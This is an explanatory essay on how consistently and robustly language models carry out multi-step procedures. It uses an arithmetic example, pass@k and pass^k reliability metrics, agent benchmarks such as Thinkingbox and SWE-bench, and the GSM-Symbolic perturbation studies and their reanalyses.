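# Consistency and reliability of language models on multi-step procedures

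## What would it mean for a model to have mastered a procedure?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People now give such models procedures to carry out, such as working out a tax bill or checking a refund claim against a company's policy. A procedure is a stated sequence of steps in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. A model that gets such a task right once may get it wrong on the next attempt, or when the task is reworded or has more steps. Researchers disagree about what those failures mean. Some take them as a sign that the model never had the procedure. Others attribute them to slips in carrying out a procedure the model does have, or to faults in the test. Judging between these views requires knowing what it would mean for a model to have a procedure. Right answers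 alone do not settle whether it has one, as a small piece of arithmetic can show.

### A five-step example

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested models on arithmetic procedures made of very simple operations. The specimen they print takes two numbers, x and y, and calls them S1 and S2. Five steps follow:

1. S3 = S1 + S2
2. S4 = S3 − S2
3. S5 = S4 / S2
4. S6 = S5 × S3
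5. S7 = S6 − S4

The answer is S7. Starting from 6 and 3, the steps give 9, 6, 2, 18 and finally 12. No single step is hard, but the state, meaning whatever a solver must keep track of between steps, takes some care. Step 4 uses the 9 from step 1, and step 5 uses the 6 from step 2.

Applying the procedure to 6 and 3 is one instance of the task, and applying it to 8 and 2 is another. A run is one complete attempt by a model at one instance. A benchmark is a collection of instances with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage of instances it gets right. Panda and colleagues' benchmark has 55,000 instances, with procedures of 5 to 95 steps. They ran each model once per instance, except for reruns when an output hit a length limit, and their main score counts only the first answer a model gave. Average accuracy across 15 models fell from 63% on the shortest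 procedures to 20% on the longest.

A model that scores 60% might consistently answer six in ten instances correctly and fail the other four, or it might have a 60% chance of answering each instance correctly. The difference matters to anyone relying on the model, but detecting it requires running each instance more than once.

### Why two runs differ

At each point in its output, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In many systems, the software then draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose a model working on 6 and 3 has written "S4 = 9 −" and gives a 70% probability to "3", which is right, and 30% to "6", which comes from subtracting S1 instead of S2. Three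 runs in ten will carry a wrong S4 into the later steps and end at 6, even if the model does everything after the slip correctly.

At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so the output should be the same each time, "at least theoretically" (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025), but in practice it often varies. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the last digit of a sum, and on fast servers that order depends on how many requests are being processed together. When two tokens are nearly tied, that small difference can change which one is picked. An analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), identifies changing server load as the main reason nearly all commercial models vary in this way. *Beyond Reproducibility*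 (2026) found that numerical noise mattered for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all for those near 0 or 1.

Users cannot always choose temperature zero. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 does not offer the setting, and *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026), a study of how far models can count, reports that 33 models ignore it. Testing at temperature zero can also hide errors. In the example above, it would yield the correct "3" every time, even though the wrong subtraction had a 30% chance in ordinary use.

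More can vary when a model works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer support agent given the same message may ask a clarifying question in one run, look up the account in another, and recommend passing the case to a human in a third. A single different token can cause this. So can a change to a database entry between runs, but then the model is no longer facing the same instance.

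### Consistency, robustness, reliability and structured competence

A model is consistent if it gets the same outcome each time it attempts the same instance under the same conditions. A model that returns 12 for 6 and 3 in ten runs out of ten is consistent on that instance, and so is one that returns 6 all ten times. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency by taking the success rate p for each task over repeated runs, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging the result over all tasks. A task on which the model always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task on which it succeeds half the time contributes 0. Of the two models with 60% scores, the one that always gets the same six tasks right and the other four wrong has a consistency of 1, while the one with a 60% chance on every task has a consistency of 0.04.

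A steady average can hide variation between runs. In the GPT-5 study mentioned above, the model wrote test cases for the same 43 software requirements three times. The success rate stayed close to 96% in every run, but the number of valid test cases changed from run to run for ten of the requirements.

Robustness means keeping the same success rate when the instance changes in ways that leave the procedure the same. A robust solver does as well as before when S3 to S7 are renamed A to E, or when 6 and 3 are replaced with 8 and 2. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1, so a model that drops from 60% to 45% scores 0.75. Their changes include rewordings ("cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan"), altered data formats and tool faults, but not new numbers like those in the arithmetic example.

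Reliability includes more than consistency and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, add predictability and safety. Predictability means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so about eight in ten of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Safety here means only that failures do bounded harm. A refund agent that fails by asking a needless question is safer than one that fails by deleting the customer's record. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide a rare disaster.

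They also consider all four parts independent of raw capability. For consistency, this is true of models with middling average success but less so of models near the top. By the same formula, a model with 50% average success can have a consistency anywhere from 0 to 1, but a model with 95% cannot fall below 0.81.

A solver has structured competence in a procedure when it has mastered the general rule and can apply it to any instance the rule covers. For the five steps, such a solver could handle 6 and 3, or 0.4 and 0.7, or steps of the same kind in a new order. A tester can measure consistency and robustness by running the model again, but has to infer structured competence because no test includes every instance.

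### Several rules fit one right answer

In terms of x and y, the first step gives S3 = x + y. The second subtracts S2, leaving S4 = x, and the third gives S5 = x/y. The fourth multiplies this by S3 to get x(x + y)/y = x²/y + x, and the fifth subtracts x, leaving x²/y. A solver who knows this can square the first number and divide by the second, which gives 36/3 = 12. This shortcut is right for every pair of inputs for which the procedure has an answer, and it skips all the intermediate values.

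Suppose a solver misreads step 2 as S3 − S1 but does the other steps correctly. S4 becomes y, S5 becomes 1, S6 is x + y, and S7 is x, so the final answer is always the first input. On 6 and 3 the solver gets 6, where the right answer is 12. On 5 and 5 the solver gets 5, which is correct. The error goes undetected whenever the two inputs are equal, because the right answer, x²/y, is then x. Panda and colleagues draw their whole-number inputs at random with replacement, and with inputs from 1 to 10, about one pair in ten will match by chance.

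Even the 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. A solver who only doubles the first number also gets 12, because 6 is twice 3.

| Rule the solver applies | 6 and 3 | 5 and 5 | 8 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five steps as stated | 12 | 5 | 32 |
| x²/y | 12 | 5 | 32 |
| Step 2 misread as S3 − S1 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Double the first number | 12 | 10 | 16 |

A single well-chosen test, with inputs 8 and 2, exposes both wrong rules, but no choice of numbers will distinguish the five steps from the formula x²/y. To tell those apart, a tester has to ask for an intermediate value, or change a step and check whether the answer changes too. If step 5 adds S4 instead of subtracting it, the right answer for 6 and 3 becomes 24, but a memorised formula still gives 12. Whether using the formula counts as mastery depends on what the procedure is for. The formula is enough for someone who only wants the final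 number, but not for an auditor who needs to see S5.

### Three explanations of a success

The first version of Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026) gave three possible explanations for a model's good results: general logical competence, repeated application of learned procedures, and pattern matching that only mimics following a rule. The later version drops this division from its abstract and main argument, but the division is still useful because the three explanations lead to different expectations.

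If a model has a general rule, changing the numbers, names or wording should make little difference to its accuracy, and repeated runs should agree apart from the occasional slip. It will still fail more often on longer procedures. A solver who gets each step right 99% of the time and makes independent errors finishes five steps without error about 95% of the time and ninety-five steps about 38% of the time. This success rate falls gradually as steps are added, with no sudden drop at a particular length.

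A learned routine that works only within a limited range looks the same as mastery when tested inside that range. Dai and Fan compare it to counting on fingers, which works perfectly until the fingers run out. The model gives consistent answers when a problem is repeated, and moderate variations don't hurt its performance. But its success rate drops sharply past a certain length, number size, or quantity of values to hold at once.

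If a model relies on pattern matching, it should do best on problems that resemble its training text. A model trained on many worked examples with small whole numbers might produce 12 because similar text tends to continue that way. It should succeed less often with unusual inputs or unfamiliar names, even though the steps are no harder. On longer procedures, it should fail early and unevenly because close precedents are scarcer. Repeating the same problem may not reveal the pattern matching, since a strong association gives the same answer every time.

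So repeating the same problem is the easiest check, but it is the least able to distinguish between the explanations. Varying the problem is better at identifying pattern matching. Testing longer problems helps to distinguish a general rule from a limited routine, but only by showing how accuracy declines with length, and a routine with a wide enough range will pass any practical test. A model could also mix approaches, using a general rule for addition and relying on familiar examples for division.

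A person who understands the five steps perfectly will probably make mistakes too if they have to do ninety-five of them in their head, but nobody would conclude that they cannot subtract.

### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of language in concrete situations. Speakers have limited memory and get distracted, so real speech is full of false starts and broken rules, and linguists have to infer from it the system of rules the speaker has mastered. Chomsky also insisted that a grammar describes what speakers know and leaves open how they produce a sentence. By that standard, the solver with x²/y might pass. But the method matters more for a procedure than for a grammar, because the steps are often part of the request.

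The psychologist Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), argued that researchers should apply the distinction to machines, chiefly to programs that classify images. He illustrated it with examples from humans and chimpanzees. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Infants drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported. Poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but the reason might have been only the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because he failed even when he did not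 have to speak, the case for a missing competence became much stronger.

A correct answer doesn't always show competence, since the solver who misread step 2 still gets 5 and 5 right. A solver with the correct rule may also write 9 − 6 in one run out of ten, so an error doesn't always show that competence is missing. The pattern of errors helps a little, because an occasional 6 among many 12s looks like a slip, while a 6 every time looks like the wrong rule.

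It is not always clear whether a language model's limit is one of competence or performance. Random token sampling is easy to class as performance because it happens after the network has computed its probabilities and a tester can often switch it off. An inability to carry a long running total is harder to classify. It may resemble a person's short memory, or the model may only ever have had a routine for short cases. Several disputes about whether a test was fair to the models depend on how such limits are classified.

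Enthusiasts can misuse the distinction by excusing any failure as a matter of performance, and sceptics can misuse it by holding machines to a standard that people do not meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls the sceptics' bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. The examples of the infants and the chimpanzee suggest a way to test either side's claims, which is to name the supposed obstacle, remove it, and try again. If memory was the problem for the person who broke down somewhere in the ninety-five steps, they should get most of the answers right with pencil and paper, but the solver who misread step 2 will still return the first number, even with all the working written out.

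## If a model succeeds once, will it succeed again on the same task?

A test with one run per task estimates pass@1, the average success rate of a single run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that most tests of agents (models working inside a scaffold) estimate only pass@1, from one run per task. Testers who repeat the tasks also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

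### Two agents with the same score

Suppose an agent has a chance p of succeeding on a task, and its runs are independent. The chance that k runs all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that all k succeed is pass^k = pᵏ. To score a whole benchmark, the tester calculates the metric for each task and then averages the results.

Taking the average last makes a large difference. For example, two agents could both have a pass@1 of 50%. Agent A always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Each task therefore scores either 1 or 0 on both measures, and A's pass@8 and pass^8 are both 50%. Agent B has an independent 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, so its pass@8 is 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%, and its pass^8 is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%.

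As k grows, pass^k falls towards the share of tasks that the agent never fails, and pass@k rises towards the share it has any chance of solving. Scores for different values of k are therefore not comparable. An agent with a pass^3 of 30% could be much less consistent than one with a pass^20 of 30%.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) used the older measure, pass@k, for programs written by a model, counting an attempt as correct if it passed unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's behaviour). *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure whether a customer-service agent would handle the same request properly every time. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model, uses tools to look up and change records, and has to follow a written company policy. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the correct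 state. GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, solved fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

### Estimating the two measures from a limited number of runs

Nobody knows p. A tester has n runs of a task with c successes, and there are two ways to go from there.

One is to use the observed success rate c/n in place of p, which gives (c/n)ᵏ for pass^k. The other is to look at every possible group of k runs among the n and count the share in which all k succeeded. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the estimates are:

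- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Only one of the 45 ways to choose 8 of those runs avoids both failures, so counting combinations puts pass^8, the probability that eight runs all succeed, at 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising the success rate of 0.8 to the eighth power gives 16.8%.

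The counting method is unbiased, meaning its estimates would average out to the true value if a tester repeated the whole experiment many times. Each group of k runs has a probability pᵏ of containing only successes, so the average share of all-success groups is also pᵏ. The power method overestimates pass^k on average, because a lucky count raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* showed that the same method underestimates pass@k.

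Being right on average doesn't make the counting method accurate on a single task. Here is what a tester would see in ten runs if the agent's true chance of success were exactly 80%, so that the true pass^8 was 16.8%:

| Successes in 10 runs | How often this would happen | pass^8 by counting groups | pass^8 by raising to the 8th power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
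| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Weighted by how often each row occurs, the counting estimates average 16.8% and the power estimates average about 28.7%. But the counting method can return only four values here, and three of them are far from the true value. Agarwal and colleagues read the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience, but ten runs are too few to support that reading. Across hundreds of tasks, the counting method's errors largely cancel out, while the power method still overestimates.

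In one experiment, Agarwal and colleagues ran a customer-support agent 16 times for each combination of task and customer personality. When checking whether a customer could have a refund, the agent failed one or two of the 16 runs with each personality, a success rate of 88% to 94%. The estimated pass^8 was 50% with one failure and 23% with two.

### Twenty runs of 507 office tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to recent models on a large scale. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks at five invented companies: a retailer, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank and a consultancy. Each company has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy of about 900 to 3,700 words. As in τ-bench, a second language model plays the person making the request.

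In one task, an employee with read-only access to an admin panel asks for write access after a promotion. The bank's policy is to handle a change of level as a new access request. Li and colleagues show a failed run in which the agent looked up the employee, confirmed his current access, and tried to grant the new level directly. The tool returned an error because he already had access to the application, and the agent did not recover.

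When a run ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state for that task. The run fails if a required change is missing or wrong, or if the agent changed anything it shouldn't have. On 30 of the tasks, the agent's last message must also meet a condition, such as not revealing confidential information about a hotel. The agent may use any sequence of steps to reach the right result. The software resets the database before every run, so an earlier attempt can't affect a later one.

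The team ran 18 models 20 times on each task, most of them at temperature 1.0. That makes 10,140 runs per model. Five of the models did as follows:

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass@20 | Tasks solved 20 times out of 20 | Tasks never solved | Tasks in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 79.09% | 241 | 106 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 91.12% | 128 | 45 | 334 |
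| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 71.01% | 231 | 147 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 93.89% | 68 | 31 | 408 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 89.35% | 38 | 54 | 415 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 are less than a point apart on pass@1, well within the margin of error. A test with one run per task would have shown them to be about equal. But Astra solved 231 tasks on every run, compared with 68 for Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once, 476 compared with Astra's 360. Astra is much closer to agent A, and Kimi-K3 to agent B. Astra would be the better choice for handling a fixed set of requests unsupervised, once the user has found out which ones it can handle.

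The pass^20 figures may not all come from the same formula. Li and colleagues say they use the power method, which raises each task's success rate to the 20th power, because counting groups of 20 gives zero for any task with even one failure and so barely separates the weaker models. Under the power method, a task with 19 successes still contributes 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. That is why Kimi-K3's pass^20 is 17.60% when it solved only 13.4% of the tasks all 20 times. For Astra the difference is smaller, 46.89% against 45.6%. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is exactly 241 divided by 507, which is what counting would give. The power method would give the same number only if Opus 5 had almost no tasks with 18 or 19 successes, which is hard to believe when it solved 160 tasks sometimes but not always. The Opus 5 figure therefore appears to come from counting, which would make it slightly low compared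 with the rest. Ranking the five models by the number of tasks they solved all 20 times avoids this problem and gives the same order.

### Stable and unstable tasks

Opus 5 succeeded 20 times in a row on 241 of the benchmark's 507 tasks and failed 20 times in a row on 106. These results would be impossible in practice if it had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task. The probability of 20 straight successes on a task would then be 0.665²⁰, or about 1 in 3,500, so the benchmark would most likely have no tasks with 20 straight successes. It would also have none with 20 straight failures.

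Differences between the five companies don't explain this either. Opus 5 did best at the retailer, where it scored 80.71%. If that were its chance of success on every retail task, it would have solved about 1.4% of them 20 times out of 20. So most of the difference must be between individual tasks, including tasks at the same company with the same policy and tools.

For a given pass@1, pass^20 is lowest when every task has the same chance of success, and highest when the agent either always or never solves each task. Astra's pass^20 was 46.89%, and the highest it could have been is its pass@1 of 58.31%. Astra differs from Kimi-K3 mainly in having fewer unstable tasks, which a model solves on some attempts and fails on others. Astra had 129 of these tasks and Kimi-K3 had 408. Their success rates on them were similar, at about 50% for Astra and 55% for Kimi-K3.

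An agent that succeeds on all 20 attempts at a task may still fail it later. With a 95% chance of success on each attempt, it would get a perfect record more than a third of the time, and with an 86% chance, about one time in twenty. Astra would presumably fail some of its 231 tasks if it ran them a few hundred more times.

The pattern also bears on whether these failures are slips. A slip shouldn't happen in all 20 runs. On the 147 tasks that Astra never solved, it more likely misread the request or the policy in the same way each time, like the solver who always subtracted S1 instead of S2, or else it lacked something the task required. (A mistake in the expected answer would look the same, although the team checked each task by hand for that.)

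The unstable tasks are harder to interpret, because a pass or fail on the final database can't distinguish poor execution from a lucky guess. Kimi-K3 plausibly has the ability to do many of the 476 tasks it solved at least once, and fails them only through poor execution. The average task takes between four and nine actions, depending on the company, and an agent acting at random would almost never leave the database exactly right. But success can depend on one decision, such as whether the policy allows a refund. An agent that knew how to process refunds but had no idea whether to grant one would also succeed about half the time.

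### How much of the variation comes from the simulated user?

Each run opens with the same user message, but GPT-5.4-mini writes the user's later replies at a temperature of 0.3, so their wording may also vary between runs. This is why Li and colleagues describe their reliability figures as covering a range of user interactions. The figures reflect a little robustness to wording as well as consistency.

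The simulated user can also make mistakes, although it is instructed not to invent facts. The team audited 19,390 of its replies, and two language models judged that about 6% contained a contradiction or an unsupported claim that could affect the task. That figure is probably too high, because two people who checked 60 of the flagged replies each confirmed only about half. They also checked 60 replies that the models had passed and agreed with the models on all of them.

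The rate depended heavily on which agent the simulated user was talking to. It was 1.7% for Opus 5, 10.4% for GPT-5.4 and 23.9% for the older GPT-5.2. An agent that asks for details the user doesn't have may be more likely to get an invented answer, though the audit did not test this. The audit also did not include Astra or Kimi-K3, so it doesn't show whether the simulated user treated those two alike.

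Still, the user is unlikely to cause most of the instability. Of the 15,000 conversations in the audit, 5,843 had no generated user reply because the agent never needed one, and fewer than one in ten of the rest contained a flagged reply. Nobody has measured the user's share directly. Doing so would require replaying fixed replies and measuring how much the results still varied.

### Coding agents, and why a steady score can mislead

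Coding agents are also inconsistent, even though their tests involve no simulated user. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) ran agents three times on each of 284 programming tasks, such as answering questions about a large program or reorganising its code. GPT-5.4 had a pass@1 of 43.49% but solved only 29.2% of the tasks all three times. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 31.63% and 14.4%. If each model had been equally likely to succeed on every task, they would have solved about 8% and 3% of the tasks all three times, so again the agents could solve some tasks much more reliably than others. Another language model does part of the grading, which may have added to the variation between runs.

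*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran each task three times while deliberately making tools return the kinds of errors real services produce, such as timeouts. Pass@3 hardly changed, but pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. The agents could generally work around the errors at least once in three attempts, but not every time.

In ordinary runs of the same benchmark, without these errors, a model's average score on the largest group of tasks typically varied by only about one percentage point between runs. A model can have a stable average and still solve different tasks in each run. If agent B attempted 500 tasks with an independent 50% chance of solving each, its score would have a standard deviation of only 2.2 points. Nearly every run would score between 45% and 55%, but the list of solved tasks would be different each time.

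Real agents come close to this. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which an agent has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. They used three models with freely available weights (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2), two scaffolds and two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

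So a new version of an agent that scores 33% where the old one scored 31% may simply have had a better day. Many published improvements are about this size and come from one run each. (The number of runs needed to detect a real difference is a question of test design, which comes later.)

The task-by-task figures are worse. DeepSWE-preview on one of the scaffolds had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Of the tasks it solved in an average run, fewer than half could be expected to be solved five times in a row. Devstral-2 on the other scaffold did better, with 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same measures.

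### Why identical runs come apart

Bjarnason and colleagues also ran every agent at temperature zero, which removes the random draw of tokens, and the scores still varied. Qwen3-32B on one scaffold scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. The spread was larger than at the normal temperature in four of the six pairings of model and scaffold, and smaller in none. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the increases may be due to chance, but there is no sign that temperature zero made the scores steadier.

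The remaining variation comes largely from the rounding described earlier, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can add 100, 0.4 and 0.4 and get either 100 or 101. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101. Real machines keep more digits, but they compute the score of a single token through many long sums of this kind, one after another.

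The order changes because a graphics processor splits a long sum into parts, adds up each part and then combines the subtotals. The best way to split the sum depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is handling together. Different hardware can also change the order.

When a rounding error changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, the model computes everything that follows from different text, no matter how small the error was.

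Bjarnason and colleagues show two runs in which Qwen3-32B, at temperature zero, had to add a method to a part of the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical in both runs. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", which mean nearly the same thing. The first run correctly guessed which file it needed and searched only that file, but it put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code, and solved the task.

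Repeated runs of the same task generally diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview on one scaffold, the first difference typically came at the 5th token at normal temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero, both near the start of a run. Most of these differences are probably harmless, since two runs can be worded differently throughout and still make the same fix. Bjarnason and colleagues expect more variation in longer tasks, because each difference can affect more steps. This is reasonable, but they did not test it by comparing tasks of different lengths.

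Some variation comes from outside the model. Tools can respond at different speeds or return different results, and a request can fail. Thinkingbox counts such technical errors as failed runs, although they were rare in the conversations the team audited.

Temperature zero can also lower a model's success rate. DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% on one scaffold and from 34.4% to 19.2% on the other. It lost more than a third of its successes on each, and its runs were still not consistent. Devstral-2 scored about the same at both settings.

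### When trying again is a fair answer

One objection to pass^k is that it is too strict. If a checker can pick out a good run, an agent that succeeds one time in three is still useful, and variation between runs is what makes retries worthwhile. Bjarnason and colleagues also make this point. Five attempts raised DeepSWE-preview's score from 34.4% to 52.9%, while an agent like A would have gained nothing from the extra attempts.

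I think this is right wherever two conditions hold.

To benefit from repeated attempts, the user needs a way to recognise a good run without already knowing the answer, and a failed run must do no lasting harm. A programming task with thorough tests meets both conditions, because the user can run the tests and discard any attempt that fails. But reaching 52.9% requires picking a correct attempt whenever at least one of the five is correct. SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests to do this, while a programmer with a new problem has to write their own tests.

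Office work of the kind in Thinkingbox often meets neither condition. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models to see how many would have looked finished to someone who couldn't see the correct database. In 81% of them, the agent had made at least one change and ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no error message. Suppose a company's agent gets a task right half the time, and the company retries the task until a run meets all three criteria. If every correct run and 67% of the incorrect ones meet them, the first accepted run will be correct only about 60% of the time.

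In 43% of the failed runs, the agent also made an unwanted change, such as creating a duplicate record or editing an unrelated one. Thinkingbox restores the database before the next attempt, but in real use, a customer whose booking was wrongly cancelled may not be able to get it back because someone else has taken the room.

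## Does success survive a change of wording, numbers or symbols?

Because repeating one instance cannot separate memory from a general rule, testers also change something the procedure does not depend on and compare success rates before and after. The five-step arithmetic procedure, which starts from 6 and 3 and ends at 12, allows four kinds of change:

| Change | Example | What a drop would suggest |
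|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "S3 = S1 + S2" becomes "add the first two numbers and call the result S3" | The model relies on a certain phrasing or layout |
| New numbers or names | 8 and 2 replace 6 and 3, or A to E replace S3 to S7 | The model remembers the answer, or handles some numbers better than others |
| An irrelevant fact | "S2 was 4 last week" | The model uses facts because they are there, or takes this one to matter |
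| An unfamiliar convention | The same steps in base nine | The model's skill is tied to the usual convention |

Paraphrasing a problem or changing its numbers leaves the procedure the same. Adding an irrelevant fact means the solver must also work out what to ignore. Switching to base nine changes the procedure, because the solver has to carry at nine instead of ten. A sum that equals 12 in base ten is written as 13 in base nine, meaning one nine and three units, and a model that slips back into base ten will answer 12. A drop in accuracy in base nine is therefore not strictly a failure of robustness, but a solver that understands carrying in general should be able to adjust.

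### School mathematics with new numbers

The best-known test of this kind starts from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and conditions that kept the answers sensible. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test. They then ran 25 models on every version, showing eight worked examples before each question. A further set of questions added a fact that looked relevant but did not affect the answer.

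| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant fact added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in existing questions, and most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Scores stayed closer to the original scores when only the names changed than when only the numbers did. They suggested that language models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

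Their own results make that claim hard to apply to every model. GPT-4o's score fell by only a tenth of a point when the names and numbers changed. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did slightly better on the new questions. For the strongest models of 2024, the evidence for the claim came almost entirely from adding irrelevant facts to the questions.

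### How solid is the drop?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) reanalysed the published scores in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. Taking each model separately, they found that only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new questions and one did significantly better. When they pooled the models in small groups chosen to be roughly independent, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

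Two of those four significant results probably come from a copying error. In the table that Mirzadeh and colleagues published, five base models have the same score and standard deviation on the new questions as their instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow instructions. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version both score 25.6%, for example, although one got 50% of the original questions right and the other 33%. The two affected results are those for Gemma-7b, one of the three models that supposedly got worse, and Llama3-8b, the one that supposedly got better.

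*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) supports this suspicion with a rerun of 20 of the open models. Gemma-7b's drop shrank from 24.4 points to 0.3, and Llama3-8b lost 7.6 points where it had appeared to gain 13.6. Updated model files or small differences in set-up could also explain some of these differences. The analysis allowed templates to differ in difficulty, so 50 versions of one question did not count as 50 independent pieces of evidence. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, but only Phi-2's remained significant after a correction for having run 20 tests.

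The other 19 models may still have been affected. In the same rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new questions, and the average score across all 20 fell by 5.3 points. A score near 50% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so a real fall of five points would often not be statistically significant. But the 19 falls are not independent evidence, because many of the models are closely related and all of them answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions were slightly easier than the new versions, every model would tend to score lower on the new ones.

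The originals do seem to have been easier. Długosz and colleagues found that the new questions contain larger numbers, and when they allowed for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight affected models. Ivanova and colleagues had already noticed the problem in a template about toys. The original question has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. There are 62 toys in total, so the answer is 14. The template draws the number of bouncy balls from between 85 and 200, so it can never produce the original question. From a separate test of addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers, and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is close to the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole benchmark, although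 a single template can't show that the cause is the same throughout.

Mirzadeh and colleagues checked for arithmetic mistakes. In Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions, 98.9% of the equations were correct on GSM8K questions and 98.3% on the new ones. In a problem with three equations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two percentage points. The model's accuracy fell by eight, so arithmetic mistakes explain only part of the drop, at least for this model.

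The two sides also disagree about how much a score should vary. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores on the 50 versions were more than 12 points apart, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of fragile reasoning. But if a model had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, chance alone would give its scores a standard deviation of 4 points, and the published standard deviation for Gemma2-9B is about 3. Mirzadeh and colleagues grant that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but reply that a solver who really understands a question should get every version of it right, so there should be almost no variation. This reply assumes that the solver never makes arithmetic mistakes.

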